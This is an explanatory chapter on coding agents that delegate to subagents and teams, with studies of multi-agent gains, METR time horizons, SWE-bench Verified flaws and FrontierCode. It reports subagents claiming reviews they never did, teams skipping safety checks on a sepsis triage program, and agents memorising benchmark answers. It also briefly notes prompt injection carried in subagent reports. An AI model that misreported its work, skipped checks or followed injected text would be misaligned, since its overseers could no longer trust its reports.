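A programmer can check a test, even without training, by recreating the bug and seeing whether the test fails. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a person with no formal training in software who used agents to build a healthcare platform. This person told them, "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and recreated faults to confirm that the tests failed. In the shop, the programmer could put the original line back into `parse_price` and run the new test again. If the test still passes, it doesn't detect the bug.

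## Delegating tasks to other agents

A coding agent can pass part of its work to another agent. To do this, the model makes a tool call, as it does to read a file, and the harness starts a second agent loop. The agent that received the human's request is called the main agent, and the one it starts is called a subagent.

Suppose the main agent has repaired `parse_price` and two jobs remain. Other functions in the shop's code may also fail on commas, and the repair needs more tests. The main agent starts a subagent for each job. One of these delegations might go as follows:

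1. The main agent writes a task description: "Find every other function that converts text to a number. Run each one on '1,299.00' and report its name, file and result. Don't change any files."
2. The harness starts the subagent with a nearly empty context window. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the window normally contains the task description, the subagent's standing instructions, the project's instruction file and a short record of the repository's state. It doesn't contain the earlier conversation or the files that the main agent has read.
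3. The subagent works in its own loop with its own tools. The harness can withhold the editing tools from a subagent that only needs to search. This one finds `parse_weight`, runs it and gets 1.
4. The subagent writes a report, and the harness returns it to the main agent. The subagent's searches and the files it read stay out of the main agent's history.

Meanwhile, the other subagent writes tests for `parse_price` and reports which ones pass. The main agent reads both reports, fixes `parse_weight` and runs the full test suite.

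Delegation saves space in the main agent's context window. If a subagent reads ten 400-line files, it takes in about 40,000 tokens, but its report may be only 300 tokens long. The harness then sends the report instead of the files with each of the main agent's later requests. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for side tasks like finding the project's shared function for formatting dates.

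The empty context window is also a weakness. If the programmer mentioned earlier that the shop will soon accept German prices such as "1.299,00", the subagent writing the tests receives this information only if the main agent includes it in the task description. Claude Code can instead start a fork, a subagent that receives the whole conversation, but a fork's context window is much fuller from the start.

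### Teams and background tasks

An ordinary subagent reports to the agent that started it. In Claude Code, it can start its own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation.

In an agent team, the members also send messages to each other. If the agent checking the parsers finds the German prices in a data file, it can directly tell the agent writing the tests. Without a team, it would have to pass the information through the main agent. This difference is now smaller because recent versions of Claude Code give some subagents a messaging tool too.

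Background tasks run while the main agent or the programmer does something else. Claude Code now runs subagents this way by default and notifies the main agent when one finishes. Earlier versions sometimes reported results for a subagent that was still working. Agents can also schedule work for later. According to Cognition, Devin can schedule its own recurring sessions and carry information from one to the next. The shop could use this to check each week for new functions that mishandle commas.

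### Separate working copies and merge conflicts

Agents that edit the same folder at the same time can disrupt each other. If one runs the test suite while another is halfway through renaming a function, the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the first agent's work. To avoid this, Claude Code can give a subagent a Git worktree, a separate folder with its own version of the files. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a stronger separation, in which each agent under a coordinating Devin has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs.

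The copies eventually have to be combined. Git does this automatically when the changes affect different parts of a file. When two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the lines should contain. A conflict would occur if one agent removed the commas in the last line of `parse_price` while another rewrote that line to handle currencies.

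A merge without conflicts can still break the program. One agent might give `parse_price` a second input for the currency while another adds a new page that calls it with only the price. The changes are in different files, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict. JavaScript doesn't report the missing input either, so the new page may show wrong prices. Lecture slides from UT Austin warn against running tasks in parallel when both have to settle the same data format, or when one needs the other's unfinished design.

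*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a simple system for coordinating 16 agents. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository in its own container. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own changes to the shared repository and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

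### Three projects that used many agents

The best-known early result in favor of delegation comes from web research rather than programming. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a main agent running Claude Opus 4 that divided each question among subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. This system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time.

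Much of the gain probably came from the agents doing more work. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The research system also depended on good task descriptions. When the main agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic cautioned that most programming tasks involve less work that can be split among agents in parallel than research does.

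In early 2026, the 16 agents in Carlini's project, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler for the C programming language, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and about 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can build a working version of the Linux operating system.

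No main agent assigned the tasks, and Carlini did not direct the programming. Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the harness, adding tests for mistakes that the agents kept making. This work mattered most when the agents began to compile the core of Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. A failure then pointed to particular files, so the agents could work on different bugs again.

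The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which complete the translation, have bugs. Even with every optimization on, the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's with none. Carlini could not fully fix several of these problems, and toward the end, new features often broke old ones. The developer Simon Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has created several widely used compilers, reviewed the compiler's code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

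Cursor's experiments were larger still. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Agents kept their claims too long or failed to release them, which left others waiting, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A looser system of claims removed the waiting, but the agents then chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. Cursor eventually gave the agents separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them without talking to each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

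With this arrangement, the agents spent about a week in January 2026 building a web browser of more than a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak and that the project had nearly 30,000 commits. Most commits caused no merge conflicts because the planners divided the work well. Lin could stop a run but not steer it. Cursor put total use at trillions of tokens but did not publish the cost.

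The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly. It could not run JavaScript because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it. Agents also used outside libraries for parts they were probably meant to write themselves, since Lin's instructions had not covered the use of libraries. Cursor let agents commit code with small errors because checking every commit would have slowed everyone down, and other agents usually fixed the errors within a few commits. In another experiment, agents spent three weeks moving Cursor's editor from one web framework to another. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

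A programmer who disliked the publicity around Cursor's browser then built a basic one with a single Codex agent, in three days and 20,000 lines of code. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) tried it on a real page, and almost everything appeared correctly. Cursor had a different aim, which was to study its harness rather than produce a usable browser. But the smaller project shows that building a browser that could display simple pages did not require thousands of agents, at least when a skilled person guided the single agent.

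### The case for a single agent

Walden Yan of Cognition made the best-known argument against delegation in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He argued that subagents misunderstand their tasks because they lack context. For example, if subagents each build part of a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*, one might draw a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and another might make a bird that moves nothing like the original.

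Sending every subagent the full conversation would help with this, but not with Yan's other concern, that every action involves unstated decisions. Suppose the agent checking the shop's parsers also repairs them and makes each one return 0 for empty text. The agent writing the tests, working at the same time, may decide that empty text should cause an error. Either choice is reasonable, but the repaired parsers would fail those tests. A single agent would have made the decision once and had it in its history for later steps. Yan therefore recommended using one continuous agent and summarizing older steps when the history grew too long.

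Ten months later, Yan (2026) softened this position in *Multi-Agents*. Models had become better at using tools and at passing on what a collaborator needs to know, and Devin could now manage other Devins. Yan still advised letting only one agent write code while the others contribute searches, advice or reviews. Agents that managed others tended to give overly detailed orders about code they had not studied, and to assume that the other agents had information they had never received. Yan also argued that the browser and the compiler had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. Carlini's experience supports this, since his agents got stuck on Linux until GCC provided a way to check each file separately.

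Anthropic has also become more cautious about subagents. *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies to move the work of many specialized subagents into one main loop. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, a single agent that loaded extra instructions when needed often did better work than a group of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. Some companies had simply given each department its own subagent. The advice mostly concerns business agents, such as customer service agents, so it is indirect evidence about programming. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a full context window measurably harms the work, when tasks can run in parallel and their details can be discarded, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools.

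None of these arguments measures how much subagents improve code. Carlini and Lin did not test one agent working alone on the same project for comparison, and Yan's examples are illustrations.

### Measuring the gain from subagents

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) made that comparison. It used tasks that require writing a whole program or library, because fixing a bug usually leaves little work to divide among agents. In the benchmark NL2Repo, the agent receives a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it receives a program's documentation and a runnable copy of the program, called the reference program, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Both benchmarks use hidden tests to grade the result.

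The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ten at each of three difficulty levels, and ran them in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one setup the agent worked alone. In the other, they added a sentence allowing it to delegate to up to 20 subagents at once, all working in the same folder. It delegated in every run, typically starting 7 to 10 subagents. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The researchers then repeated the ProgramBench comparison with two newer models.

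| Hidden tests passed and average cost (Lyu and colleagues) | One agent | With subagents | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02 | 70.6%, $11.56 | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69 | 77.4%, $18.32 | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77 | 71.0%, $5.52 | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50 | 84.2%, $14.30 | 2.6 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, calculated using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for all three models. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so these gains could be partly chance, although subagents improved the results in all four comparisons. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the agent with subagents passed 88%.

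For the same money, a single agent did as well as or better than one with subagents. After $3 had been spent on a ProgramBench task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the setup with subagents had not yet produced a working program. A setup that used a cheaper model for the subagents scored 2 points lower than a single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

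Subagents didn't always save time either. On NL2Repo, they cut the average run from 27 to 19 minutes. NL2Repo's tests check each module (a separate part of the library) on its own, so modules that agents write in parallel pass early. On ProgramBench, runs with GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes with or without subagents. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, which works only once the main agent has connected the parts.

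### Why subagents help more on hard tasks

On ProgramBench, subagents helped most on the hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues ran 16 hard tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average gain from using subagents was 8.8 points. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the hidden tests, while the agent with subagents reached 77%.

The researchers suspected that the single agent was not checking its work enough. They read 17 of its runs on hard tasks, and in each one it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. In one case, it declared a database tool finished without ever connecting it to a database. The researchers added an instruction to try out the whole reference program first, record its output and compare every recorded behavior at the end. With this instruction, the single agent passed 75% of the tests on atlas, almost as many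 as with subagents.

Across the hard tasks, the instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised the cost by 275%. Much of the instruction's average gain came from a few large improvements. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 from subagents, so it was a very good substitute for subagents on some tasks but did little on most.

Newer models seem to need less help. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% of the tests on atlas without the instruction, and subagents added only 2 points. The instruction no longer raised the model's scores. The single agent worked for more than an hour on the average hard task, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol.

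Lyu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of subagents on hard tasks is shrinking, since the average gain fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points across the three models. The medians make this less certain. The median gain rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points before falling to 3.1, and on the ten hard tasks in the random sample it grew from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. Better self-checking explains what happened on atlas, but it is too early to say that subagents are becoming unnecessary.

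The researchers also found evidence of two other benefits in longer runs on three hard tasks. They told the agents to keep working whenever they stopped, for up to 20 hours alone or usually 4 hours with subagents. The agents working alone eventually made only small edits to the same code. In all six comparisons, an agent restarted with an empty context window every three hours improved faster during the first hour than one that continued its old conversation. On delta, a program that displays diffs, the GPT-6.1 Sol agent that continued its old conversation spent the first hour checking only the coloring of code, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The restarted agents read the manual, tried many options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons the final scores were close, so restarting mostly brought the gains sooner.

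The remaining benefit may come from dividing the code into modules. On the delta task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the agent with subagents wrote 22 files and got a clearly higher final score at equal cost. Restarting the single agent did not eliminate the difference. But on another task, the single agent also wrote one large file and scored about as well as the agent with subagents, so this explanation has the weakest evidence of the three.

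Dividing the work also caused failures. On a task called solar, which translates a language for digital contracts, the main agent added an error check that wrongly rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a form found in every line that imports another file. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. In an extra test with an interpreter for the language Lua, subagents wrote the standard libraries while the main agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed a connection to the core that no agent was assigned to build. Its absence caused most of the failures on tests that only the single agent passed.

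Lyu and colleagues also repeated part of the study in Claude Code with Opus 5.5, running each task once. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost, and the gain again came from hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo tasks, subagents lowered the average from 94.4% to 90.5%, because of a single task. The researchers mention another team that built its own multi-agent system for ProgramBench and found the largest gains on easy tasks, so which tasks benefit most may depend on the harness.

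Yan's warning about conflicting decisions fits the failures on solar and Lua better than it fits the averages, which were slightly higher with subagents. For most tasks, the price of subagents is a stronger objection. A programmer who wants a better result can first ask one agent to check its work more thoroughly, or restart it when progress slows, and keep subagents for hard projects that divide into separate parts. The `parse_price` repair is too small to need them.

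### Agents in teams check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model that acts responsibly alone still does so in a team. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

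No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and meet the cost goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and sending 73 home would cost $144,500 (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500), or $1,445 per patient. A program that met the cost goal could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

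One study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not message each other. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model, and most setups ran about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

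Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. In another experiment, the agents built a program that recommends news articles, and the popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

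The main reason appears to be that no agent treated the whole program as its job. Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read and label the records of every run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program on real data, to discover the missed cases, and to attempt a repair when they did discover them. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. The Claude model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news experiment, the same behaviors explained the gap clearly only for Opus 4.7.

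The researchers tried several obvious remedies, but none consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They had the agents review each other's code, with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and gave the team a group chat. They also told every programmer to take responsibility for the safety of the whole program. The group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models.

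In the most reliable remedy, the manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document of safety requirements for everyone. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task for all five models, and on the news task for all but Opus 4.6. On sepsis, the lead alone worked well for three of the five models, while the document alone helped only modestly. The document did not make agents test more, and probably just made them more cautious.

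The experiment made the problem easy to produce because the manager had to split a small program into eight parts and could not edit files itself. The main agent in Codex or Claude Code decides what to delegate and usually keeps working on the code. This difference may explain why Lyu and colleagues found the opposite on hard tasks, where agents with subagents ran more comparisons with the reference program than single agents did. But the pattern seen in the sepsis teams also appears in the Lua interpreter's missing connection and in Cursor's equal-status agents, which avoided hard problems. In the shop, the main agent could prevent this by making one agent responsible for running the full test suite after the merge and fixing whatever fails.

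### What the human sees of delegated work

A programmer usually sees only the main agent's summary, however many agents did the work. Each subagent condenses its work into a report, and the main agent condenses the reports into an answer. If a subagent used its own subagents, their findings are condensed once more.

The programmer probably didn't write the subagents' instructions either. In Claude Code, the programmer can choose a subagent by name, but the main agent writes the task description. In Cursor's browser project, planner agents wrote the tasks for worker agents, and Lin could not correct a misunderstanding during the run.

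Programmers can read the full records of the agents' work. Claude Code lists the running subagents, and the programmer can open one to read its steps or send it a message. It keeps these records for 30 days by default. When a background subagent needs permission for an action, the prompt names the subagent. Each managed Devin has a link to its own session, and Cognition says the coordinating Devin can also read the complete records. But with dozens of subagents, reading every record would take much of the time that delegation saved.

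A subagent's report may be wrong. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which agents claimed in their final reports to have done reviews that did not appear in the records of their work. A report can also contain instructions that the subagent copied from a web page or file, which could mislead the main agent. Claude Code marks some suspicious passages before the main agent reads them, and it never treats a message from another agent as the human's approval.

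Suppose the subagent checking the shop's parsers can't run one of them because a library is missing, and mentions this in the last line of its report. The main agent then tells the programmer that it has checked all the other parsers. The diff doesn't show that one was skipped, because nobody changed that parser. The programmer would have to open the subagent's report to find out.

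## How large a task coding agents can now complete

The coding tasks described so far range from a one-line repair to a compiler of 100,000 lines. Lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty, since a bug that takes days to find may need only a one-line fix. METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

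1. People with expertise in the relevant field do a set of tasks while METR times them. The first set combined two existing collections with 66 new, shorter tasks.
2. The model attempts the same tasks in a harness, and METR records which ones it completes.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

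The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and *b* is 1, it completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A programmer who needs this model to succeed at least 80% of the time can expect that only on tasks of two hours or less, a quarter of its horizon.

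The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In METR's original data for 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 7 months, or increased a little more than threefold in a year (METR, 2026).

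The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent works alone. The agent may be much faster. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a single agent spent about 40 minutes on a typical ProgramBench task, although writing such a program would take most people far longer. An agent can also run for hours on a task that a person would finish in minutes, for example if it keeps repeating a mistake.

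### How certain the hours are

Time horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in METR's set, and with few failures it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%.

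Many of the human times are also estimates. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Timing people is slow and expensive, because a 30-hour task takes up most of a working week for each person who tries it.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable, but the reversal is still a good reason not to read much into one model's result.

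The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging only the successful attempts. If two people finish in four hours and a third gives up after ten, the task counts as four hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

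The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to faster people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

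Equal multiples of time can also differ in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of human time, so the problem affects comparisons with models from a few years ago more than comparisons among recent ones.

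### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Companies that release models have more often advertised a simpler number, the share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 repair tasks that a model solves. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

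OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task was to make a tool called pyreverse read type hints, the notes in Python code that give a value's expected type. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation` because the original programmer had written one, but the task description didn't mention it. An agent that repaired the tool without creating a function of that name would fail the tests.

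In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests checked all three.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required an input called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, the web framework in the task, had added an input with this name around version 4.1.

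To check other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question each one for up to 15 rounds to draw out details it could have learned only in training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that the official fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and official fix from its ID number alone. Every model OpenAI tested had memorized details of at least some of the tasks.

The flawed tests make this knowledge more useful. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass, while a model that programs better but doesn't remember the name may fail. So a higher score may reflect a better memory of the answers.

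The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass these without inside knowledge, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Tao and colleagues' best result with GPT-5.6 was 85.7%, so some of the model's successes probably depended on remembered details or lucky guesses.

The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in its directory of benchmarks. The benchmark can still be useful for comparing two harnesses with the same model, as Liu and Han did, because the model has the same memory in both. It is much less useful for deciding which of two models is the better programmer.

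OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its researchers found fewer signs that models had memorized the answers, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. But problems soon emerged in SWE-Bench Pro too, including the broken tasks and copied fixes described earlier.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Better tests would not solve every problem with these benchmarks. METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Cognition designed the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which the company released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

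The project's maintainer lists criteria for each task and marks some as blockers, which a change must meet before anyone would merge it. A change scores the combined weight of the criteria it meets, or zero if it misses any blocker.

Suppose the `parse_price` task has two blockers: prices must come out right (50% of the weight), and the change must affect only `prices.js` and its tests (30%). Readable code is an ordinary criterion (20%). A correct repair that is hard to read scores 80%, while a correct and readable repair that also reformats the checkout page scores zero because it fails the second blocker.

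Tests check most of the behavior, a program can check the size and location of the diff, and a language model judges the style. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, a language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose.

One task shows how strict the standard can be. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` in a C++ project and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change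 scored zero.

Opus 4.8 was nevertheless the best model on the first version. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 came second on the 50 hardest tasks with 6.3%, but it used as little as a quarter of the tokens. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on all the tasks and 3.8% on the 50 hardest.

Cognition replaced this version with FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version in November, the highest score in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score can't be compared directly with Opus 4.8's because the versions differ. If version 2.0 still gives zero to any change that misses a blocker, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes met every blocker, since no change can score more than 100%.

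FrontierCode is probably a better guide to everyday usefulness than SWE-bench Verified, but it has limits. Cognition sells a coding agent and runs the benchmark itself. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to look for flaws. The first announcement gave no score for human programmers. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many human changes that their projects had already merged, so a skilled programmer might also score well below 100%.

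### How much faster programmers work with AI

An agent that completes a task may not save its user time, because the user still has to describe the task, wait, check the result and sometimes repair it. Researchers have to time programmers at work to measure the overall effect.

In METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet they believed it had made them faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

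This result comes from a trial that took place when the longest time horizon was about an hour, and the tools have changed a lot since then. The trial was also a demanding test for AI tools. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people with expertise in a field, but a developer who has worked on a project for years may finish a task much sooner than an expert who has never seen the code, which leaves less time for an AI tool to save.

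METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but found that the design no longer worked well, as it reported in February (METR, 2026). Developers tended to hold back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they might be randomly assigned to do those tasks without AI.

This can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer has a routine task that takes ten hours by hand and two with an agent, and a delicate one that takes five hours either way. The agent would cut the total from 15 hours to 7. If the developer enters only the delicate task in the trial, the researchers will find no benefit.

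Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, it isn't clear how much of that hour to count toward each task. Telling developers to work on one task at a time would make each task easier to time, but it would remove one of the main ways agents save time.

METR has looked for other methods. In February 2026, its researcher Amy Deng used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by METR's own staff to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Such records can include work that nobody would have done without an agent, and finishing that work quickly saves less time than it appears to.

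A newer study design gives every participant the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

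Participants in this design can't hold back tasks that suit AI, because the researchers choose the task. But the pilot compared two models and had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of using an agent. It also covered only one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits agents best.

### Which tasks agents do well

Agents do best when a computer can check the result. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks. Epoch AI found that, among several measures of AI progress, those with faster recent growth mostly concerned programming and mathematics. In both fields, developers can use automatic checks to train models with reinforcement learning.

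Results are worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But the models are improving. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

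Real work inside companies also seems harder for models than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The task lengths from benchmarks were 33 times the length OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's.

Those ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the models' general capability scores. But the gap is probably real, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The employees' tasks were both harder and more difficult to check, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

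The shop's programmer could meet the same difficulty. A test can check whether an agent has fixed `parse_price`, but not whether it has made the checkout page less confusing. An agent given the second task could pass every test and leave customers as confused as before.

Larger tasks are also harder for agents. A repair in SWE-bench usually changes a few lines in one place, while a whole program has many parts that must work together. In the original ProgramBench paper, no model passed all the tests for even one program. The strongest agents in the original NL2Repo paper passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average. Lyu and colleagues later tested agents working alone, which scored 79.5% on a sample of ProgramBench tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and 67.7% on a sample of NL2Repo tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

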